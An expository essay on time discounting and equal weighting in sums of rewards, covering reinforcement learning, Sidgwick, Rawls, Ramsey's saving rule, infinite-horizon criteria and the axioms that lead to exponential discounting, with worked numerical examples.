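# Time, discounting and changing desires in models that add up reward

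## What it means for a sum of rewards to treat all times alike

Many models of choice score a course of events by giving each moment a number and adding up the numbers. Economists use such sums to describe how people save, and governments use them to weigh the cost of a dam today against its benefits in fifty years. Almost every task in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn by trial and error from numerical feedback, takes this form. Philosophers have applied the same arithmetic to the pleasures and pains of a life. Any such sum needs a rule for how much each moment counts. The simplest rule is to count them all equally, and people have argued since the nineteenth century over whether a rational person has to follow it. The question is harder to settle when the person's desires change over time.

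### The return and the discount factor

The number for a single moment is its *reward*. Where the model is about a person's good, a reward stands for a satisfaction: how well things go for that person at that moment. Time runs in steps, which may be seconds or years. If the rewards from now on are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the *return* G is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so a reward k steps away has a weight of γ to the power k. Setting γ = 1 gives equal weighting, since every weight is 1 and the return is a plain total. With γ below 1, the weights shrink by the same proportion at every step, which economists call exponential discounting. They usually quote a discount rate ρ instead, where γ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a rate of 2 percent a year means a yearly γ of about 0.98.

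Suppose a person can have either dinner tonight, with a reward of 6, or a concert two weeks from now, with a reward of 10. Each time step is one week, and the choice affects no other rewards.

| γ | Weight after two steps | Concert's contribution to the return | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | concert |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 8.1 | concert |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 4.9 | dinner |

The rewards are the same in every row, and only the discount factor γ changes. The choice flips when γ² = 0.6, or γ is about 0.775.

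*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that discounting is optional in a task with a definite end, where γ can be 1. In a task without an end, a reward of 1 per step and a reward of 2 per step both add up to infinity, so the undiscounted total cannot rank them. With γ = 0.9 they come to 10 and 20. Discounting also helps with computation, because standard methods for finding the best course of action have strong guarantees of converging when rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). These are good reasons for an engineer to discount, but they give no reason to think that a satisfaction is smaller because it comes later.

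In reinforcement learning, reward is a signal for training a system, and it need not measure anyone's good. Suppose a designer gives a robot +1 for escaping a maze and 0 otherwise. If the discount factor γ is 1, an escape on step 5 has the same return as an escape on step 500, so nothing in the training favors speed. The designer can fix this by setting γ to 0.9 or by giving a reward of −1 for every step inside the maze, and can choose whichever works without taking a view about the value of time.

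*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts the economist's discount factor, which describes how willing someone is to trade present for future consumption, with the one in reinforcement learning, which is often just a setting that the user tunes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), a paper on when adding up rewards can capture a goal, makes a related distinction between goals that belong to the agent itself and goals that a designer has for it. An engineer can set the discount factor γ to 0.99 without claiming that next year's happiness matters less than today's, but someone who uses that value in a sum meant to measure a person's good is making that claim and needs to justify it.

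### Weights, addition and desires

Discussions of time and value often confuse three questions that can be answered independently: how much weight each time gets, whether the value of the whole is the weighted sum of the values of its moments, and which desires, past, present or future, determine the value of each moment.

The weight can stand for more than one thing. In their economics review *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including uncertainty and changing tastes, and "time preference" only for a preference for having utility sooner. Both can produce the same numbers. If there is a 10 percent chance each week that the concert series folds, a concert worth 10 has an expected value of 8.1 two weeks ahead, the same figure that γ = 0.9 gave, even though the person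 has no time preference. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) lists three uses of γ in reinforcement learning: expressing time preference, allowing for an unknown end date, and keeping the learning stable. Only the first is in dispute here. As Podgorski (2025) remarks in *Rationality and Time Bias*, nobody thinks it irrational to prefer the more certain of two dinners.

Adding up rewards is a separate assumption from weighting all times equally. Consider three days with rewards of 1, 5 and 9, the same days in reverse (9, 5, 1), and a level run (5, 5, 5). Under equal weighting, all three total 15. With γ = 0.9, the rising sequence totals 12.79, the level one 13.55 and the falling one 14.31. Someone who prefers the rising sequence to the other two may reject *additivity*, the assumption that the value of the three days is the sum of their separate values, with order and combination making no difference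 beyond the weights. She can do so without thinking that the third day matters more than the first. The essay *Well-Being and Time* asks whether a week counts as good simply because its days had more good in them than bad.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reports a theorem, proved by the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960, that gives the exact condition for when a sum can represent a ranking of sequences. Leaving technical conditions aside, a consistent ranking of sequences with three or more entries fits a sum if and only if the comparison between two sequences never depends on the entries they share. Someone who likes wine now and then, but not every day, violates this condition, because she wants wine on Tuesday only if she had none on Monday. The textbook's solution is to include in each day's description whether she had wine the day before. This works well enough for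 wine, but it looks less promising for someone who cares about the shape of a whole life, because each day's description would have to include most of her biography.

Suppose the person scores the concert at 10 today, but two weeks later she has lost interest in that kind of music and scores the same evening at 4. Equal weighting gives the concert's number a weight of 1, but it doesn't settle whether that number is 10 or 4, and the choice between dinner and the concert depends on which it is. Philosophers who hold that people benefit when their desires come true face a general form of this problem. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* (2025) observes that in many cases a person wants something at one time and gets it only at another, when the desire has gone.

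Economists have mostly set aside the problem of changing tastes. Frederick and colleagues note that applications usually assume one unchanging utility function for convenience, though most economists would admit that tastes change. Webb (2026), in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, drops this assumption. His model has one schedule of weights for delays and a different utility function for each date of decision. A natural example is a government department whose official discount rates stay the same while ministers with different priorities come and go. Each minister applies present priorities to the entire future and does not anticipate a successor's. Webb assumes that present desires determine each decision, which leaves open whether they should.

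### Senses of "symmetric in time"

A claim that a way of valuing is neutral about time can mean equal weights, weights that depend only on delay, or equal concern for the past and the future. The first is the strongest demand on how a person weighs the future, and Bowling and colleagues give a test for it. A fair coin toss selects one of two futures, and one of those futures has an extra step inserted before it. A person with γ = 1 doesn't mind which future is delayed, even if one is far better than the other. If the futures are worth 10 and 6 and the extra step has no reward, the expected return is 8 either way. With γ = 0.9, the expected return is 7.5 if the better future is delayed and 7.7 if the worse one is.

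Requiring weights to depend only on delay is a much weaker condition. A reward three years away must get the same weight whether the person is judging in 2026 or in 2036, but that weight can be arbitrarily small. Exponential discounting meets this condition, and Frederick and colleagues see a kind of "evenhandedness" in it, since moving two dated outcomes by the same amount never changes which is better. But each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion, so later rewards count for less than earlier ones. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about 35 percent of the weight of a reward now.

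Discounting can depend on delay alone without being exponential. Webb reports that the British government uses a rate of 3.5 percent for delays of up to 30 years, 3 percent for 31 to 75 years and 2.5 percent beyond that. The proportion lost per year falls as the delay grows, but the calendar date plays no part. Podgorski's Garfield violates the condition that only delay matters, because he would rather have an operation without anesthetic on a Tuesday than with anesthetic on a Monday, merely because he hates pain on Mondays. Wanting champagne on one's birthday is different, since the desire is tied to the birthday, and if the birthday moved, the champagne should move with it.

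In *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, Callender (2023) separates neutrality about calendar dates from neutrality about whether something is past, present or future. He argues that the two together imply exponential discounting. They don't imply γ = 1, which he says requires the stricter principle that delivery times make no difference.

Equal concern for past and future is a separate matter. *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases* calls people future-biased if, other things equal, they would rather have good events ahead of them and bad events behind them. Podgorski describes feeling sad as he left the cinema because a film he had awaited for years, which was as good as he had hoped, was now in the past. The return starts from now, so it gives all earlier rewards a weight of zero, whatever γ is. This doesn't affect most choices. If the person's past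 rewards total 40, counting them turns 6 against 10 into 46 against 50, and the better option stays the same. The omission matters if something she does today can still fulfill or defeat a desire she had years ago.

### What counts as a change of desire

Many things can lower the concert's number without changing what the person wants. Her circumstances may change, as when the hall burns down. Her information may change, as when she learns that a student will replace the soloist. Or her hearing may fail, so that she wants to hear the music as much as ever but gets less from it. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* quotes a passage in which the philosopher John Rawls insists on impartial concern for all parts of one's life but accepts reasons of this kind. He wrote that a near advantage may count for more because it is more certain, and that a sensible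 person allows for changes in her situation and in her "capacity for particular enjoyments". In all these cases she can score evenings by the same standard, applied to different facts or different odds.

Earlier consumption also belongs on this list. Someone who ate Italian food last night and would like Thai tonight still has the same tastes. Frederick and colleagues make the same point about habits, which they prefer to treat as effects of past consumption on present enjoyment that leave the underlying utility function unchanged.

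When a person's desires change, the standard by which she scores what happens changes too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this formally. An ordinary model of sequential choice has a set of possible states, a set of actions, probabilities for what follows each action, and one reward function that scores every step. The paper replaces that one function with a family of reward functions, and two of them can give different scores to a step with the same starting state, action and result. This suggests that we can test whether a person's desires have changed by holding fixed everything that happens, including what she knows and feels, and asking whether her earlier and later selves would still score it differently.

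The test doesn't settle every case, because whether a person's desires have changed can depend on a prior view about what makes a life go well. Callender mentions that he once preferred chocolate ice cream to coffee ice cream and now doesn't. For someone who thinks that only pleasure counts, this is a change in capacity, since coffee ice cream now gives him more pleasure and pleasure was always the standard. For someone who thinks that what counts is getting what one wants, it may be a change in the standard.

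Giving every time equal weight seems impartial. A toothache next year will hurt as much as the same toothache today, so it seems a mistake to count it for less only because of its date. This impartiality depends on a stable measure of satisfaction that gives each time a number before the times are weighed against one another. Felt pleasure and pain may supply such a measure. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) argues that most of the case for zero discounting applies to them, and that it carries over less well to the satisfaction of preferences. When desires change, 10 and 4 can both be correct scores for the same evening, and weighting all times equally does not settle which to use. A defender of equal weighting can reply that we should settle the scores first and then count all times alike. But settling the scores may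 already require favoring the desires of one time over those of another, which is the kind of partiality the defender wanted to rule out.

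## The case for equal weight at every moment, 1874 to 1928

Sidgwick (1907), the best-known defender of equal weighting, had a way to score each moment before weighing it against others. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874 and usually read by philosophers in its seventh edition, he held that a person's good consists of desirable consciousness. In his view, only the person having a feeling, at the time she has it, can judge directly how desirable it is. If the concert will bore her in two weeks, its score is whatever a boring evening is worth to her then, regardless of her enthusiasm today.

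### Sidgwick's principle and Rawls's restatement

Sidgwick's principle is that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". The words "as such" allow two qualifications. A person may reasonably prefer a present good because it is more certain, and a week ten years from now may matter more than this week if she will then have greater means or a greater capacity for happiness.

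Suppose a woman can take a trip this year and get 6 units of enjoyment from it, or wait until she has learned the language and get 10, with a 70 percent chance that she will still be able to go. Waiting has an expected value of 7, so Sidgwick would have her wait. If the chance were 50 percent, the expected value would be 5, and he would have her go now. The probability accounts for the uncertainty of waiting, and the reward accounts for her greater capacity to enjoy the trip, while the discount factor γ stays at 1.

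Sidgwick offered this as an axiom and said it seemed to him as self-evident as "if equals be added to equals the wholes are equal". He thought it holds on any theory of a person's good, so long as that good is a "mathematical whole" whose parts occur at different moments of a life. That condition comes close to assuming additivity, and he didn't defend it separately. He admitted that a person can misjudge how a present feeling compares with one she only remembers or imagines, which makes it harder to put a whole life's feelings on one scale.

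Rawls (1999) restates the case in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, and keeps the equal weights and both qualifications. He objects that someone who discounts "is not viewing all moments as equally parts of one life". But he does not treat the good of a life as a sum over moments. He denies that each period has a separate utility function, and he thinks that, other things equal, a plan with rising prospects is better than one with declining prospects, even if the total enjoyment is the same.

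Rawls also replaces pleasure with a measure adapted from another passage in Sidgwick. A person's good is the plan she would choose after careful reflection if she knew all the relevant facts and could vividly imagine how each option would turn out. This measure depends on what she wants when she reflects. Rawls assumes that a person who achieves her aim usually still wants it, and he requires that she be able to affirm her plan at every moment of her life. But if, on full reflection, she would choose the priesthood at 20 and reject it at 50, there may be no plan she can affirm at both ages, a difficulty that does not arise when her good is measured by pleasure, as it is in Sidgwick.

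### Three arguments for equal weights

Philosophers have tried to back up the axiom with arguments. The simplest goes as follows:

1. If one of two goods deserves more concern, the goods must differ in some way that affects their value, such as size or likelihood.
2. A later date is not such a difference. A pain that is further off will be no less painful when it comes.
3. So a later date alone is no reason for less concern.

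Parfit, in *Rationality and Time*, calls the point about pain by far the best objection to caring more about what is near. He then imagines Proximus, who knows all the facts, thinks clearly, and still postpones pains even though this makes them worse. Proximus can accept the point about pain and reject step 1, because he cares both how bad a pain is and how soon it comes. Step 1 assumes that he must not care how soon it comes, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Parfit adds that a purely self-interested person can't use the argument against Proximus, since a pain is just as painful when it is someone else's.

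The argument applies to pains without assuming that desires stay the same. In the concert example, it doesn't determine whether to use today's score of 10 or the later score of 4.

Brink's *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (2010) sets out another argument, based on compensation. Someone who sits through unpleasant dental work at 40 is compensated by keeping her teeth at 70, but when a government burdens one citizen to benefit another, the burdened citizen gets nothing back. This is why many philosophers object to adding up welfare across people but accept adding it up within a life.

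This shows that equal weighting is not unfair to a person's earlier self, but not that discounting is a mistake. A person with γ = 0.9 also makes sacrifices only when she gets more back later, and she insists on a higher return. If she takes 9.5 now instead of 10 next year, she has received something for her loss, and the dispute is over whether it is enough. The argument also assumes stable desires when the benefit consists in getting what one wants. Suppose someone gives up her evenings at 25 to make partner in a law firm, and at 40 no longer cares about the law. She gets the partnership she wanted at 25, but it is hard to say that it compensates her.

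The remaining argument is that people who seem to care about when something happens really care about another feature that varies with the date. One can test this by taking a case in which it seems sensible to care about timing and holding that feature fixed. If the concern disappears, it was about the feature rather than the date. Sidgwick's qualifications fit this pattern. Brink adds that if a person's prime is when her resources can bring her the most happiness, she should spend more of them then. He compares this to a parent who cares equally about two children and spends more on the one with a disability. He also allows that a life that improves may be better than one that declines. On that view, equal concern for every part of her life would give a person reason to put good things later.

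This explains many reasonable preferences, but it doesn't explain Proximus's concern for nearness, which remains when everything else is fixed. It may also allow too much. In Brink's formulation, the timing of a good has no importance except through its contribution to the value of the life. Someone who thinks early pleasures make for a better life could discount heavily and still claim to satisfy that formulation. To refute her, we would need a theory of what makes lives go well, which the principle of equal concern does not provide.

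Like the economists, Podgorski separates changes in taste from a preference about time itself, which leaves open how to weigh old desires against new ones. He concludes that most of the major arguments on both sides have serious weaknesses, and that direct intuitions about cases may be the best evidence. This might not have troubled Sidgwick much, since he based his own principle on intuition.

### Ramsey's saving problem

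In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey applied equal weighting to a whole nation to work out how much of its income it should save. The compensation argument does not help here, because many of the people who save will die before the benefits arrive. Ramsey declared that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". Weakness of imagination was his explanation of why people discount, and he gave no further argument that they are wrong to do so.

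In 1925, Ramsey had seemed to accept discounting. Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, quotes an after-dinner talk from that year in which Ramsey said that the world will eventually cool and everything will die, but that "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing". He may have changed his mind by 1928, but Dasgupta prefers the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was describing his own attitude in the talk and public policy in the paper.

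Ramsey stated his other assumptions explicitly. The community goes on forever without changing in size or in its capacity for enjoyment. Enjoyments at different times are independent and can be added. The community always has the same motives for saving, so no later generation will squander what an earlier one saved. Ramsey assumed equal weights, additivity and stable desires together, and worked out what follows from them.

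Let U(x) be the rate of enjoyment from consuming at rate x, and V(a) the unpleasantness of working at rate a. Net enjoyment is U(x) − V(a). Each extra pound of consumption adds no more enjoyment than the one before. Over an endless future the plain total of net enjoyment will usually be infinite, so Ramsey measured how far the community falls short of a ceiling. He called the ceiling *bliss*, B, the highest rate of net enjoyment that the community can reach or approach. The best plan is the one that makes the total shortfall as small as possible:

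∫ (B − [U(x) − V(a)]) dt, taken from now on without end.

Suppose bliss is 8 and time runs in steps. One plan gives net enjoyments of 5, 7, 8, 8, 8, ... and another gives 6, 6, 7, 8, 8, .... Both totals are infinite, but the shortfalls from bliss add up to 3 + 1 = 4 for the first plan and 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 for the second, so the first is better by 1. Ramsey could have made the totals finite by discounting, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) credits him with moral integrity for not doing so.

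From this he derived the rule that the rate of saving, multiplied by the marginal utility of consumption, should equal bliss (B) minus the current rate of net enjoyment. (Marginal utility is the enjoyment that one more pound of consumption would add.) Ramsey's paper includes a short proof that he owed to the economist John Maynard Keynes. Suppose the nation saves z pounds a year. If it spends one pound more this year, it gains the marginal utility of that pound. But it will then need about 1/z of a year longer to build up the capital it would have had by the year's end. Everything after that happens 1/z of a year late, so the nation has 1/z of a year more at its present level of enjoyment and 1/z of a year less of bliss. It therefore loses (B − current net enjoyment)/z. At the best rate of saving the gain equals the loss, and multiplying both by z gives the rule. The lost bliss counts in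 full, even though it lies indefinitely far in the future, because γ is 1.

Ramsey illustrated the rule with a family on £500 a year, ignoring labor. He assigned a utility of 2 to spending £150 a year, 3 to £200, 4 to £300 and 8 to £5,000, the level he called bliss. The table shows Keynes's reasoning applied to three ways of dividing the £500.

| Spend | Save | Shortfall from bliss | Cost of spending £1 more | Gain from spending £1 more |
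|---|---|---|---|---|
| £150 | £350 | 6 | 0.017 | at least 0.02 |
| £200 | £300 | 5 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| £300 | £200 | 4 | 0.02 | at most 0.01 |

If the family spends £150, it should spend more, and if it spends £300, it should save more. The rule holds when it spends £200 and saves £300, because the marginal utility of a pound is then about 1/60, and 300 × 1/60 = 5. The family should therefore save 60 percent of its income, which Ramsey conceded is far more than anyone would normally suggest. The present rate of interest makes no difference to the answer unless it is zero.

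Later models give similarly high saving rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a simple economy in which investment returns 5 percent a year, using values that three economists chose in their studies of climate change. William Nordhaus's discount rate of 3 percent implies that the nation should save 40 percent of its output. Nicholas Stern's rate of 0.1 percent, with the same utility function, implies 98 percent. William Cline didn't discount at all, but his values imply only 67 percent, because he assumed that extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer. In this economy people get richer over time, so that assumption favors earlier generations.

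The saving rate of 98 percent depends on the utility function as well as the weights, so it does not by itself refute equal weighting. Cline reached a lower figure, also without discounting. Rawls agreed that maximizing a total could impose excessive hardship on earlier generations and that discounting would reduce it, but he thought the real mistake was to maximize a total.

Ramsey did study discounting later in the paper, and argued that the rate must be constant if successive generations are to share one system of preferences. If each generation discounted the next fifty years at a higher rate than later years, people in 1928 would compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, while people in 2000 would compare them at the higher one.

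### When totals are infinite

A human life ends, so the undiscounted total of its rewards is finite. For a nation, or anything else that a model treats as going on forever, the total can grow without limit. Sidgwick's allowance for how certain future enjoyments are sometimes prevents this. If humanity has a 1 percent chance of dying out each year, the expected value of a steady yearly enjoyment shrinks by 1 percent a year, and the expected total is finite even though γ is 1.

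Some problems then have no best answer. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the mathematician David Gale, an endless line of generations must share one cake that never spoils or grows. Each extra slice does a generation less good than the slice before, so it is always better to even out the shares. But an endless line can share the cake equally only if everyone gets nothing, which is the worst outcome. Any other division can be improved by spreading the cake more evenly.

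Where a best plan does exist, economists needed a way to find it without comparing infinite totals. The *overtaking criterion*, which HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions* traces to 1965 papers by Christian von Weizsäcker and Hiroshi Atsumi, compares running totals. One stream of rewards is at least as good as another if, from some step on, its running total is never behind. For example, the stream 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and so on has running totals of 0, 0, 3, 6, 9, while a constant 1 has running totals of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The first stream draws level at the third step and is ahead from the fourth step on, so it ranks higher. A single gain can also decide the ranking. The stream 5, 1, 1, 1 and so on beats a constant 1 because its running total is always 4 higher.

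Sometimes neither stream stays ahead. Jonsson (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, gives a case in which stream A alternates 2, 0, 2, 0, while stream B starts with some reward c and then alternates 2, 0, 2, 0. With c = 1 the running totals are:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Stream B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
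| A's lead | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The stream with the larger running total changes at every step, so the overtaking criterion cannot rank the two streams. The same is true for any c between 0 and 2.

The *average reward* criterion is the limit of the running total divided by the number of steps. It can compare A and B, and it ranks them as equal because both average 1 per step. But it would still rank them as equal if c were a million, because any one-time gain shrinks to nothing when averaged over an endless future. For the same reason, it gives 5, 1, 1, 1, ... the same value as a constant 1. A nation that cared only about its long-run average could let any finite number of generations starve without lowering that average.

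Jonsson discusses a compromise, *average overtaking*, which takes the average of the leads. In his example, A leads by 2 − c at odd steps and by −c at even steps, so its average lead is 1 − c. A is therefore better if c is below 1, B is better if c is above 1, and they tie if c is 1. Very slight discounting gives nearly the same answer, because for any γ below 1, A's discounted return exceeds B's by 2/(1 + γ) − c, which approaches 1 − c as γ approaches 1. Jonsson cites an earlier result that average overtaking and this limit identify the same plans as best when a system has finitely many states and actions.

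Even these criteria depend somewhat on timing. When c = 0, stream B is stream A starting one step late, and both overtaking and average overtaking rank A higher, even though B contains the same rewards with each neighboring pair swapped. Jonsson's condition for equal weighting allows this because it requires only that swapping two rewards makes no difference. By repetition, that covers any finite number of swaps, but turning A into B takes infinitely many. Anyone who is indifferent to every reordering has to deny that some improvements make a stream better. For example, raising the second reward in A from 0 to 2 gives 2, 2, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, which is better at one step and worse at none. The new stream is also a reordering of A, since each has an endless supply of 2s and of 0s, so someone indifferent to all reorderings must rank the two equally.

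The economists Tjalling Koopmans and Peter Diamond found a related obstacle in the 1960s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they showed that a numerical score for every endless stream cannot give all generations equal weight if it rises whenever one generation gains and no other loses, and changes only slightly when the stream changes only slightly. Ranking streams without numerical scores only partly solves the problem. Jonsson reports that no one can explicitly define a ranking that compares all endless streams of 0s and 1s, treats a swap of two rewards as neutral, and counts every improvement as better. Average overtaking avoids this result because it leaves some pairs of streams unranked, but it does rank every pair that can arise when a system with finitely many states and actions follows a fixed rule for what to do in each state.

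## How exponential discounting became the standard of rationality, 1937 to 2023

Ramsey was thinking of a nation when he argued that a discount rate has to be constant. In 1937 the economist Paul Samuelson put a constant rate into a model of one person's choices, and economists still use his formula, though he did not offer it as advice. Fievet (2021) argues in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* that Samuelson wanted to measure how much enjoyment people get from money, and that his theory of choice over time was a step toward that.

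### Samuelson's formula

Economists in the 1930s could observe which of two baskets of goods a person chooses. This gives a ranking, but it doesn't show whether the better basket is slightly better or far better. Samuelson proposed to watch how someone spreads a sum of money over time, on the assumption that she maximizes

J = ∫ U(x)e^(−πt) dt

Here x is her rate of spending at time t, U(x) is the enjoyment she gets from it, and π is her discount rate. The factor e^(−πt) is the continuous-time version of γ to the power t. If the money she hasn't yet spent earns interest at rate r, her best plan satisfies

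U′(x) = c·e^((π − r)t)

where U′(x) is the marginal utility of spending and c is a constant.

Suppose her discount rate is 2 percent and the interest rate is 5 percent. Under her best plan, the marginal utility of her spending falls by about 3 percent a year, so after ten years it is 74 percent of its starting level. If her spending rises from £100 to £120 a week over those ten years, an extra pound is worth 74 percent as much to her at £120 as at £100. With enough observations like this, Samuelson could trace the whole curve U.

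The measurement relies on her maximizing J, an assumption Samuelson himself called "completely arbitrary". He also noticed that someone who discounts afresh from each new date will make the same decisions she would have made at the start, but he listed this among the less important points. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* (2021), Callender quotes Samuelson's closing disclaimer that "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed". So Samuelson gave no reason why anyone should discount, or should do it at a constant rate.

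### Why only a constant rate preserves a plan

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, took up the point that Samuelson had passed over. He asked whether a person who makes the best spending plan she can today will keep to it when she reconsiders it later, if she has learned nothing new and her tastes are as she expected.

In Strotz's model, a person scores the consumption at each date and multiplies the score by a weight w(d), where d is the delay between the date of judgment and the date of consumption. The present has weight w(0) = 1. Suppose that in 1956 she decides how to divide some money between 1957 and 1958. The delays are one year and two years, so the division depends on the ratio w(2)/w(1). In 1957 the delays are zero and one year, so the division depends on w(1)/w(0), which is w(1). She will confirm her plan, whatever the sum of money, only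 if the two ratios are equal, which requires w(2) = w(1)². The same reasoning about 1958 and 1959 gives w(3) = w(1)³, and so on. If we call w(1) γ, then w(d) = γ^d for every delay d. Strotz proved this in continuous time, with no limit on how complicated the scoring of consumption could be.

Someone whose weights follow the rule 1/(1 + delay) may not keep to her own plan. Her weights for three years are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and if her utility is the logarithm of her spending, the best plan divides her money in proportion to them. In 1956 she has £110 and plans to spend £60, £30 and £20. In 1957 she has £50 left, but the remaining two years now have weights of 1 and 1/2, so she spends about £33 and leaves about £17 for 1958, although nothing has changed except the year. Someone with γ = 0.5 has weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and with £105 would plan to spend £60, £30 and £15. In 1957 she has £45 left,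 divides it two to one, and gets £30 and £15 again.

A starker example is the choice between a single reward of 10 and a single reward of 15 that comes one step later.

| Steps until the 10 arrives | Value of 10, weights 1/(1 + delay) | Value of 15, same weights | Value of 10, γ = 0.8 | Value of 15, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 3.28 | 3.93 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 0 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 12 |

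With weights of 1/(1 + delay), she prefers the 15 when the 10 is five steps away, is indifferent when it is one step away, and takes the 10 when it is available immediately. This is a *preference reversal*. With γ = 0.8, the later reward is always worth 1.2 times as much as the earlier one, so she never changes her mind. A consistent person can still be impatient. With any γ below two-thirds, she would choose the 10 at every distance and keep to her plans just as reliably. Equal weighting, the case γ = 1, also prevents reversals.

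A trader can exploit someone whose preferences reverse over time. Suppose she holds a claim to the 10 at step 5. At step 0, he offers to swap it for the 15 at step 6 if she gives up 0.4 of reward immediately. She agrees, because the swap is worth about 0.47 to her by her present weights. At step 5, he offers the 10 back for a fee of 2. She agrees again, because that leaves her with 8 now, and she values the 15 at step 6 at only 7.5. She ends up with her original claim, having given up 0.4 and then 2. This works only if she fails to foresee the second offer or cannot commit in advance to refusing it, and philosophers disagree about whether being exploitable in this way is irrational.

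Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person whose preferences reverse over time, so long as she allows for it. She can commit herself in advance, as he did by having his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, even though this meant giving up interest he could have used. Or she can choose the best plan among those she will actually follow. He also guessed that most people are born with weights that fall steeply at first, and that parents teach them to act as if the rate were constant. He attributed the view that it is foolish to discount at all to a very strict upbringing. That offers an explanation of why people like Sidgwick hold this view, without settling whether it is correct.

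According to Callender, later economists combined Strotz's theorem with the idea that preference reversals can be exploited, and concluded that a rational person may discount as steeply as she likes but must do so exponentially. Subsequent textbooks base this conclusion on axioms.

### The axioms of Koopmans and of Fishburn and Rubinstein

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern listed conditions on preferences among gambles and proved that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility. The economist Tjalling Koopmans wanted to do the same for endless streams of consumption, starting from preferences and deriving the rewards and the discounting from them. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), he found that a few simple postulates imply impatience for broad classes of streams.

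His original treatment had some technical faults. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) repaired them, and the table gives the main conditions in that version. In the table, a, b, c and d stand for consumption in one period, x and y for whole streams, and (a, x) for the stream that begins with a and continues with x. ≽ means "at least as good as" and ≻ means "better than".

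| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | (a, x) ≻ (b, x) for some a, b and x | What happens in the first period can matter. |
| Independence | (a, b, x) ≽ (c, d, x) if and only if (a, b, y) ≽ (c, d, y) | Trade-offs between the first two periods don't depend on what comes after. |
| Stationarity | (a, x) ≽ (a, y) if and only if x ≽ y | If two streams start alike, cutting the shared start and moving the rest forward doesn't change their ranking. |

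The remaining conditions are that the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and that the very remote future doesn't dominate. A person satisfies all the conditions if and only if she ranks streams by u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …, with γ between 0 and 1. The sum follows from independence, with the help of stationarity, and the constant rate follows from stationarity by an argument about ratios much like Strotz's. The entries of x and y have weights w(1), w(2), w(3), … before the cut and w(0), w(1), w(2), … after it. The ranking can stay the same in every case only if each step of delay shrinks the weight by the same proportion.

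The conditions don't mention impatience, but they rule out γ = 1 because the future is endless. One of the technical conditions is that every stream is exactly as good as some constant stream. Under equal weighting (γ = 1), no constant stream is exactly as good as 5, 1, 1, 1, …. This stream is better than a constant 1, but any constant above 1 eventually overtakes it. A constant 1.01, for example, does so after 400 steps. With γ = 0.9, the stream's return is 14, the same as that of a constant 1.4.

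HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* interprets this result ethically, as implying that a planner who counts all generations equally should let one generation starve for a minuscule gain to every later one. With γ = 0.9, by contrast, a gain of 0.01 at every step from the next one onward is worth only 0.09 today. A planner who doesn't discount need not violate sensitivity, though HET Website concludes that she must. The overtaking criterion counts all generations equally and still ranks 5, 1, 1, 1, … above a constant 1, so the first generation's welfare affects the ranking. The problem is that she will accept any finite loss for an endless gain. Since a human life ends, none of this counts against Sidgwick's principle as applied to one person.

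Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein found a simpler route in 1982. They considered single rewards with dates, writing (x, t) for a reward x at time t. Besides the usual conditions of order and continuity, and the condition that more is better, they had these two, where ~ means "exactly as good as":

- *Impatience*: if s is earlier than t and x is above zero, then (x, s) ≻ (x, t). If x is zero, the date makes no difference.
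- *Stationarity*: if (x, t) ~ (y, t + k), then (x, s) ~ (y, s + k).

From these five axioms they proved that (x, t) ≽ (y, s) if and only if γ^t·u(x) is at least γ^s·u(y). Callender describes the first four axioms as those commonly used to obtain a utility function. But one of those four is impatience, which Sidgwick rejected.

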